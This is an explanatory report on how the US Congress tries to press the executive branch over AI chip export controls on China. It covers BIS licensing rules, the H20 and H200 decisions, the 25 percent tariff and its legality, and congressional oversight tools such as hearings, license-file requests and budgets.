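# How the US Congress presses presidents to tighten AI chip export controls on China

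## Who decides which AI chips may be sold to China?

An American company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to a customer in China needs an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, decides whether to grant one. Congress gave the executive branch this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which leaves most decisions to the president and the department. Commerce may block or allow advanced chip exports without any input from Congress, according to a November 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. Since 2025, lawmakers of both parties have tried to narrow that discretion because the Trump administration has permitted sales they wanted to prevent. As of December 4, 2026, none of their main bills had become law.

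### The chips and their makers

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out a very large number of calculations in parallel. AI developers need them both to train a model, by running vast datasets through it to set its internal values, and for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers for users. Both take enormous computing power, as Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026).

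The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan is the main manufacturer, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms make the machines used in such factories. China has its own chip designers, including Huawei, but by Khawam's account they lag behind Nvidia, and Chinese factories cannot make as many advanced chips as the country's AI companies want. Because of that shortage, it matters in practice whether the US licenses chip sales to China.

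US export rules can cover a chip made in Taiwan even if it never enters the United States. The rules apply to foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of American content. They also apply to goods that meet a foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which rewrote the chip controls that October, restates both tests.

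### What Congress delegated

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Congress has long delegated much of this power to the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service (2018) described the export control statutes as a delegation of Congress's "express constitutional authority". Khawam counts four comprehensive statutes since 1949 on exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

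The current export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), became law on August 13, 2018 as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, members try to attach unrelated measures to it.

Congress wrote in ECRA's central grant of power, the U.S. Code section *Authority of the President*, that the president "shall control" exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. The Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy. The secretary also requires licenses, attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, and makes exceptions. None of these provisions sets a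 performance limit for chips or requires the Commerce Department to refuse a sale to China.

Elsewhere in the same statute, Congress did limit the department's discretion. Commerce must deny a license for an activity that would make a material contribution to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. It must notify congressional committees 30 days before it licenses militarily significant goods for a government that the Secretary of State has found to support terrorism. An ordinary sale of AI chips to a Chinese cloud company falls under neither provision. ECRA also provides for denying exports that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base, for instance by making an American-produced item scarcer for the Pentagon. It is far from clear how that test applies to chips made in Taiwan.

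Two committees have charge of the subject in Congress: the House Committee on Foreign Affairs and the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, usually called Senate Banking. Under the U.S. Code, the president must notify both of them in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations and explain the reasons. Commerce must also send Congress a yearly report on how it has carried out the statute. Neither duty gives the committees a vote. (How far Congress could go in binding the president by statute is a constitutional question of its own.)

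### When a chip needs a license

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under ECRA. These include the Commerce Control List, in which every kind of controlled good has a number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. A computer is controlled if it contains even one chip at or over the limit, so exporters cannot avoid the controls by shipping the chips inside finished servers.

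An export can also need a license because of who is involved in the sale. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations and requires a license when one of them is a party to the transaction, for example as purchaser, intermediary or end user. It usually refuses these licenses. For some listed organizations, which BIS marks with "footnote 4", the requirement also covers certain foreign-made goods, including goods that another firm will build into a component the listed organization has ordered.

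For the chips themselves, the main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication evens this out. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the recent disputes, shows how the measure works and where it can go wrong. The datasheet from Nvidia (2023) lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but a footnote adds "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut by which the hardware skips zeros in the data, and it doubles the headline speed. The dense figure, without the shortcut, is 1,979, which is also the number in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. So:

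1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations, 989.5 trillion per second, so its TPP is again 15,832. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 31,664. BIS has named the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000, which is true only if the TPP is calculated from the dense figure.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ relevant chip area (in square millimeters)

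Nvidia's datasheet does not give the area of the H200's processor, but the usual figure is about 814 square millimeters, which makes the density about 19.4. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a bill that would ban sales of the most powerful chips to China, would set its upper thresholds at a TPP of 21,000 and a density of 21. The H200 is about 25 percent below the TPP threshold but only 7 percent below the density threshold. It would stay below the density threshold if the true area is more than 754 square millimeters, so a small error in the 814 figure would not change its treatment under the bill.

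Limiting density as well as TPP closes a loophole. If a designer cut an H200 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below a limit of 4,800, but a customer could buy four and connect them. The density of each chip would still be 19.4.

Neither number measures memory. The H200 has the same dense 8-bit speed as Nvidia's older H100, and therefore the same TPP. But it has 76 percent more memory and moves data to and from it 43 percent faster, which SemiAnalysis considers most useful for running models on long texts. BIS has since added a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second to one of its rules for this class of chip. The H200's bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second.

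### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell H200s to a cloud company in Beijing. *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations sets the procedure for license applications. Within nine days of entering the application in BIS's electronic system, officials check that Nvidia has classified the chip correctly, request any missing information, and either decide the case or refer it to other departments. BIS controls AI chips on grounds of "regional stability", a category that concerns both the Defense and State departments, so both would have a clear interest in the case. The Energy Department looks mainly at nuclear uses.

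The departments then have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations. If a department doesn't respond within that time, BIS treats it as having no objection. When the departments disagree, the case goes to progressively higher levels of review.

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed |
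|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations | Each reviewing department | 30 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote of the departments | 11, then 5 to appeal |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair | 11, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The president | None stated |

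These periods add up to 90 days, the limit for officials to settle an application or send it to the president. Cases can take longer because some time doesn't count toward the limit, such as time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions or for US officials to check the buyer abroad.

Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal a case to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal it further. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State each have a vote on the Advisory Committee. If they split evenly, the decision of the Operating Committee's chair stands. So if Commerce and Energy support the chair's approval, Defense and State cannot overturn it there and must appeal to the review board or the president.

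Few cases go that far. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the committee from 2015 to June 2021, estimated that about 1 percent of applications reached it. She estimated that 5 to 10 percent of its decisions went on to the Advisory Committee, which comes to at most about one application in a thousand. Kim wrote in October 2021 to defend the system against a proposal in Congress that she thought would let any one agency dominate it, and she rejected the charge that officials routinely ignored the Defense Department. Her figures also predate the AI chip controls, which began in October 2022, so they are a poor guide to how often the departments disagree over AI chips. Kim did find that disputes increased after BIS restricted sales to Huawei in 2019 and to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2020, because the new rules did not make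 clear what officials should approve.

Much of this process rests on an executive order. Clinton (1995), in *Administration of Export Controls*, gave State, Defense and Energy the authority to review any application. ECRA requires only that "appropriate" agencies take part in decisions. Congress endorsed the 1995 procedures in the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. A later president could therefore rewrite much of the process without a new statute. The president can also dismiss the heads of all four departments, so a firm presidential decision to sell is likely to settle a dispute between them before anyone files an appeal.

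### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

BIS sets a license review policy for each kind of export, which tells officials whether to start out leaning toward denial. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each application without leaning either way. Officials can in principle approve or deny an application under either policy.

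The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on January 15, used both case-by-case review and a presumption of denial for the same chip. Officials would review an application case by case if Nvidia exported H200s from the United States to a user in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remained if a reseller shipped the chips to China from a third country, or if the buyer was a Chinese company's data center outside China.

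Case-by-case review came with conditions. The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay orders from American customers and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers to keep forbidden users from accessing the chips remotely. An application that included neither the certificate nor a commitment to supply it before export was subject to the presumption of denial.

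BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. The number of refusals therefore understates the effect of such a presumption, because it excludes companies that were deterred from applying.

### Why outsiders can do little about a decision

If BIS intends to deny a company's application, it must send the company a letter within five days of that decision, giving the legal basis and, as far as national security allows, the specific considerations behind it. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the company then has another 45 days to file an administrative appeal. The regulations give no matching right to a competitor, an advocacy group or a member of Congress who objects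 to an approval. These outsiders may not even know enough to object. Kim, in the Bass, Berry & Sims article, describes closed-door meetings after which even the applicant learns the result but not what each department argued.

Courts also have little power to review the department's license decisions. People who think a federal agency has acted unreasonably normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how judges review them. ECRA exempts the department's export control work from the main parts of that act, including the sections on judicial review, except in certain penalty cases. A challenger therefore cannot use the act to ask a judge whether a license decision was arbitrary. Challengers may still be able to claim that officials violated the Constitution or did something that ECRA plainly does not permit, but such claims are much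 narrower, and ECRA leaves officials so much discretion that it is hard for them to exceed it.

The same exemption means BIS does not have to publish a proposed rule or take public comments. BIS relied on it in January 2026, when it issued the H200 rule in final form, effective the day it was published.

Congress had already included such an exemption from judicial review in the Export Administration Act of 1979, a forerunner of ECRA. A National Academies Press volume described that act as the only major export control statute with one. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that Congress also declared its intent in the 1979 act that new controls go out for "meaningful" public comment where practicable, but the corresponding section of ECRA has no such declaration.

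The exemption keeps a chipmaker from suing in the usual way over a refusal. It also keeps critics of a sale from asking a judge to enforce the standards that Congress wrote into ECRA, such as the one on harm to the defense industrial base.

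## How did presidents tighten and then loosen the chip rules?

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the Biden administration used the discretion Congress had given it to issue three sets of chip controls, each wider than the last. The Trump administration added another restriction in April 2025, dropped it that summer, and in December 2025 agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip.

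### The Biden administration's three rounds

In October 2022, BIS began to require a license to send China any chip that scored 4,800 or more for processing performance, on the scale now called TPP, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of connected chips, and slow links leave those chips idle. The A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS also restricted chipmaking equipment and supplies for Chinese supercomputers.

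The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that met only one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. For most AI work, each chip could calculate as fast as the original.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test. A chip now came under the main control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. The H800, with a TPP of 15,832, was far above the first threshold. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the same revision also required exporters to notify BIS before shipping certain chips just below the main limits, exempted some consumer chips, and required a license for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies headquartered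 in China.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. The lower band, for which exporters had to notify BIS, started at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at a TPP of 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second:

296 × 8 = 2,368

If the H20 has the same area as the H200, 814 square millimeters, its density is about 2.9. It therefore fell below the first threshold by 32 points of TPP and below the second by about 0.3 of density, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license or a notice. But the 2023 limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's.

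BIS issued the third round in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for advanced chips to nearly the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and for buyers who accepted security conditions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized the aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving cooperative countries access to the best American models and chips. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

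Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, in guidance dated May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described its position as a "non-enforcement policy". It also reminded exporters that the 2023 license requirement for companies based in China still applied outside China, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig read the guidance the same way. By declining to enforce the published rule, the administration gave up the worldwide system but left the older limits on China in place.

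### The H20 ban and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government again imposed a restriction without first publishing a rule, telling Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China or to other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two, features that the 2023 limits had left out. Nvidia (2025) told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and had added on April 14 that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use, and that AMD's comparable MI308 came under the same restriction.

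In July, about three months after restricting H20 sales for the indefinite future, the administration said it would allow them after all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained that the United States had used the control as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing that May and June, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). His explanation is hard to reconcile with the one officials gave in April, because if the H20 posed a supercomputer risk then, it still did in July. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes some former officials' concern that such a trade could contradict the earlier US practice of refusing to negotiate with China over export controls.

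The reversal produced very little trade, partly because Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had licenses by August 27, but that it had shipped nothing under them. In its annual report the following February, Nvidia put total H20 revenue under the licenses at about $60 million.

### The decision to sell the H200

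On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the sales. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. The offer excluded Nvidia's two later chip generations, Blackwell and Rubin, as The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* noted.

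An account in Mint a year later suggests that the usual export control process had little to do with the decision. Unnamed US officials said that Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had been preparing stricter controls and believed the president agreed with them. According to the officials, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then phoned Trump and recommended the sales, and the White House gave instructions to drop the plans. The officials had lost the argument and had reason to tell the story this way, but their account is consistent with the president's authority to reject the departments' recommendations.

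The administration argues for selling because it believes China will get AI chips one way or another. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market and a reason to work harder, while American sales discourage them from trying to catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026). He preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, which leaves Washington with some leverage, and that the revenue go to American companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also saw merit in keeping Chinese firms dependent on American semiconductors, according to Mint. He presented the license conditions as strict, and told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" them. Trump said the sales would benefit American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers,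 as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### Which chips the January 2026 rule covers

BIS turned the announcement into the rule of January 15, 2026, which opened case-by-case review to some exports to China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The manufacturers' published speeds show how the limits sort the main chips:

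| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD's MI325X is within half a percent of the TPP limit of 21,000. BIS did not explain how it chose that limit, but it appears to have set it to include the chip.

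It is unclear whether Nvidia could slow down a Blackwell chip until it qualifies under the new rule, as it did with the A800 and the H20 under earlier ones. The rule's opening summary limits the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, but the regulatory text contains no such date. Even so, the rule's volume cap would restrict a chip made specially for China, because the cap is measured against American sales and the chip would have few or none.

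### How the 50 percent cap works

BIS set the cap at half of a product's American shipments, but it measured shipments in units in the rule's introduction and in total TPP in the regulation itself. The two methods give the same limit for identical chips.

Suppose that American customers have received 1.2 million H200s by the day Nvidia applies for a license. (The number is invented.) The calculation is:

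- Computing power shipped in the United States: 1,200,000 × 15,832 ≈ 19.0 billion TPP
- Half of that: about 9.5 billion TPP
- Divided by 15,832 per chip: 600,000 chips

If Nvidia has already exported 250,000 H200s to China, it can export 350,000 more before reaching the ceiling. If Americans then buy another 100,000, the ceiling will be 50,000 higher at the next application.

The American total includes all sales since the chip's launch, so the cap does not limit the yearly pace of exports. Nvidia could use up in a few months an allowance built up by its American sales since 2024. Each product also has its own cap, so AMD's exports do not reduce Nvidia's. Khawam estimated that the cap would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Commerce came close to that number within months, approving nearly 880,000 Nvidia and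 AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is in H200 equivalents and the second is a plain count of chips.

To protect American supply, the exporter must also promise not to delay American orders and certify that its sales to China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. The capacity requirement is demanding for Nvidia because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production lines.

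### What the rule requires of customers

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No organization on the Entity List may take part in the transaction or use the chips remotely. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the site where the chips will go.

Many likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, so much of the rule deals with the buyer's own customers. The exporter must give BIS a description of the buyer's screening and a list of intended remote users that are in, or have parent companies in, China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The cloud company may not pass on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application,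 unless BIS agrees. It also may not let military users or listed organizations remotely access any algorithm trained on the chips.

BIS promised to check the certifications "routinely", by any method it considers appropriate. But the exporter gets most of the information in them from the Chinese buyer, and the rule does not provide for American inspectors inside Chinese data centers. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, saw "significant verification challenges" and warned that a buyer could redirect chips once they were in China.

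The testing condition is easier to enforce because it concerns the chip and the testing happens in the United States. The independent American laboratory chooses the samples and measures their processing performance, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity. It must have no financial stake in the buyer or the exporter, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. The tests can show that Nvidia is shipping the chip it described, but not who will use it.

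BIS did not ask for public comment on the rule, but some of the Chinese buyers gave feedback on proposed conditions for H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, on December 2, 2026. According to the committee's summary of his testimony, Commerce shared the proposed conditions with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, and Teter joined a call with US agencies to present the companies' position. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that it is unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the changes. It is also unclear whether the proposed conditions were for the January rule or for the licenses that followed.

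### From a 15 percent share to a 25 percent tariff

The government first asked for a share of chip revenue in August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales to China. Bessent presented this as a model for other companies, but the government did not put the arrangement into law. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation (Fortune, 2025). A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the share was not a condition of the licenses. Nvidia warned investors that a request for a percentage of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits. The government's share of $60 million in H20 sales would have been $9 million.

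The administration used a more formal method for the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory tests must take place there. The chips therefore have to enter the United States before going to China, and the importer pays a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

Trump had imposed the tariff a day earlier by proclamation, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president adjust imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and government, and it lets the Commerce secretary add more exemptions. It also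 rules out "drawback", the refund importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. Without that clause, Nvidia could have reclaimed most of the tariff once it exported the chips to China.

Customs officers calculate the tariff on the chips' declared value at import, so it is technically no longer a share of revenue. The declared value may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays. If Nvidia declares a shipment at $80 million and sells it for $100 million, the government collects $20 million, or 20 percent of the sale.

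For most of 2026 there was little tariff revenue to collect. Nvidia received its first H200 license in February, for small amounts. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who runs BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Deliveries picked up after Beijing began granting its own import licenses, which James (2026) described in August in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. If the tariff applied to all of those chips at their sale price, it would come to about $600 million. Nvidia then stopped these shipments without explaining why, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200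 shipments to China*.

### Is the charge legal?

Critics make three legal objections. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sets out both sides of each in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) but does not predict who would win.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) says that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a license application. Several former officials cited this ban in objecting to the 15 percent arrangement. A defender could answer that the ban covers charges for handling an application, not a payment on later sales, but the words "in connection with" are broad. The 25 percent charge is easier to defend because it is a tariff under a different statute and the January rule does not mention it. Opponents reply that the administration issued the tariff and the rule within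 a day of each other to carry out a single deal. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban.

The second objection is based on the Constitution's Export Clause, which forbids the federal government to tax goods exported from any state. Under the clause, the Supreme Court has also struck down taxes on insurance for export shipments and on bills of lading, the shipping documents for exported goods. But it has allowed general taxes that fall on exporters along with everyone else, and user fees that roughly match the cost of a government service. A charge of 25 percent of a chip's value does not look like a user fee, and the administration doesn't appear to have called it one.

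The clause protects goods exported from a state, so a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to China may fall outside it. H200s that Nvidia must bring into the United States for testing do leave from a state, which makes the clause easier to invoke. But the government now collects its money when the chips enter the country, and the clause does not forbid import duties. A court would have to decide whether to judge the charge by its form or its purpose. If the chips enter only to be sent on to China, the tariff arguably falls on goods that are already being exported.

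Opponents also question the use of Section 232 because they doubt that this tariff adjusts imports. It exempts most chips for American use, perhaps all of them, so it applies mainly to chips bound for China. Trump also announced the 25 percent charge two weeks before the Commerce secretary delivered the report on which the tariff is based. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that Section 232 permits fees on imports, and in February 2026 it contrasted the statute, which authorizes tariffs, with an emergency powers law that does not.

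The administration answers in the proclamation that dependence on foreign chips threatens national security. It says that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs, and that a tariff will encourage companies to make more of them at home. Supporters can add that Nvidia would owe no tariff on H200s made in an American factory and exported to China, and that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use. These points suggest that the tariff is an ordinary import measure, but its exemptions and the refusal of refunds on re-export suggest otherwise.

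The courts may never decide whether the charge is legal, because the companies that pay it have little reason to sue. If Nvidia sued and won, the government could refuse the licenses. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, arguing that ECRA forbids such payments, but they asked for access to company records and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Congress could amend ECRA or Section 232 to forbid the charge. It could also try to authorize the charge, but a statute cannot override the Export Clause.

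## How can Congress press the executive without passing a law?

To challenge an export decision without passing a bill, members of Congress can write letters, question witnesses, read license files, delay appointments, request audits and use the yearly budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as leverage. Some of these tools require officials or companies to hand over information, but none requires BIS to refuse a license.

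### Letters, hearings and subpoenas

Any member can publish a letter to an official, who has no legal duty to answer it or do what it asks. When the government asked Nvidia and AMD for 15 percent of their China revenue in August 2025, Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked what legal authority it had, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A letter like this puts an objection on record and gives reporters something to write about.

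Hearings are more productive. Officials usually accept a committee's invitation, partly because the same lawmakers write their agency's laws and set its budget. Lying to a committee is a crime, so members who ask precise questions can learn facts that the department has not published. At a House hearing on February 24, 2026, Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, asked about H200 approvals, and lawmakers learned that Nvidia had not yet sold any of the chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Committees can also hold classified briefings. In April the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees questioned the CIA, the National Security Agency and the State and Energy departments about the effect of export controls on competition with China. The two chairmen then issued a public statement saying that the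 controls had strengthened America's lead and calling for loopholes to be closed (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026).

A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents. In nearly all committees, the majority party controls whether to issue one. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to prosecute a member of its own administration. Congress can sue instead, but that takes a long time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021.

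Congress can question companies more easily than executive officials because companies cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal advice secret. The threat of a subpoena is often enough to make them cooperate. In November 2026 Rep. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said that he and two other chairmen would subpoena Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unless Huang agreed to a date for questioning (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). They also requested the December 2 interview with Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, who appeared as asked.

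### License files and regular reports

Congress's most useful tool on chip sales is a confidentiality provision in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). BIS must normally keep license applications confidential, but it must give them to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chair or the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) asks. Rep. Gregory Meeks of New York and Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking Democrats on House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, used this right on December 22, 2025. They demanded applications, approvals, license conditions and supporting evidence on the H200 by January 12 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute*, 2025). They also called for a briefing before BIS approved any license.

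A committee member who receives confidential files may not publish them. Only the full committee can release them, after determining that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest".

Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to give Congress such files in 1975, when a House subcommittee demanded reports that American companies had filed about the Arab boycott of Israel. He cited the confidentiality clause of the export statute then in force. In a letter held by the Ford Library, he offered to hand over the reports if he received adequate written assurances, but he gave way only after the subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt. Congress later stated in ECRA that the confidentiality rules do not authorize officials to withhold information from it.

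In August 2025 Congress also required BIS to send the two committees a report every year. The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires BIS to list each relevant application with the applicant, item, user, estimated value and decision. BIS must also give the date, place and result of any checks on how buyers used the goods. The report is confidential except for the overall statistics. The first was due by August 19, 2026.

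Congress will learn little about the H200 from the annual report the law requires. The report covers only recipients in arms-embargoed countries, such as China, that are also on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. Buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba were on neither list, and the January 2026 rule bars Entity List organizations from H200 sales. The law firm Akin also pointed out in *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* that the committees could already request everything in the report. The report's main benefit is that the committees don't have to know what to request.

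### Nominees, audits and money

A single senator can delay a nominee with a hold, a notice that the senator will object to a quick vote. The majority leader can overcome it by using floor time on the nomination. Senators sometimes use holds to get documents or promises from a department. But in 2025, Senate Republicans changed the chamber's procedures to allow many lower-ranking nominees to be confirmed in one vote, which made a hold much less of a burden on the administration. There is no public record of a senator winning a change in the H20 or H200 decisions with a hold.

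The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. ECRA gives GAO access to license files, but agencies do not have to follow its recommendations, and its work can take years to have any effect. In January 2007 GAO put the programs that protect critical technologies, including export controls, on its list of high-risk government activities. It criticized poor coordination between agencies and licensing delays, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*. President Obama ordered a broad review of the export control system two and a half years later.

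Congress also sets BIS's budget, about $191 million in fiscal 2025. It could forbid BIS to spend any of that money on licensing a particular chip for China. The ban would be binding, but the president would have to sign the spending law that contained it. Cutting the budget could weaken the controls, because BIS also uses it to investigate smuggling and check foreign buyers. Lawmakers who want stricter controls have mostly tried to give BIS more resources. The bills listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances MATCH Act* include one to station more export control officers abroad and another to make it easier to hire experts.

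### The H20: letters, a restriction and a reversal

The best evidence that letters can work comes from early 2025. In late January, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, and asked him to consider restricting Nvidia's H20. Warren and Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed for tighter chip controls in early February. The government restricted the H20 on April 9.

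The administration did what the lawmakers had asked within ten weeks, but it might well have done so even if they hadn't asked. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered a review of export controls, with a report due on April 1. The House letter was directed at that review. Bloomberg reported at the time that officials were already discussing limits on the H20. DeepSeek's success had alarmed both officials and lawmakers. April 9 was also the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent.

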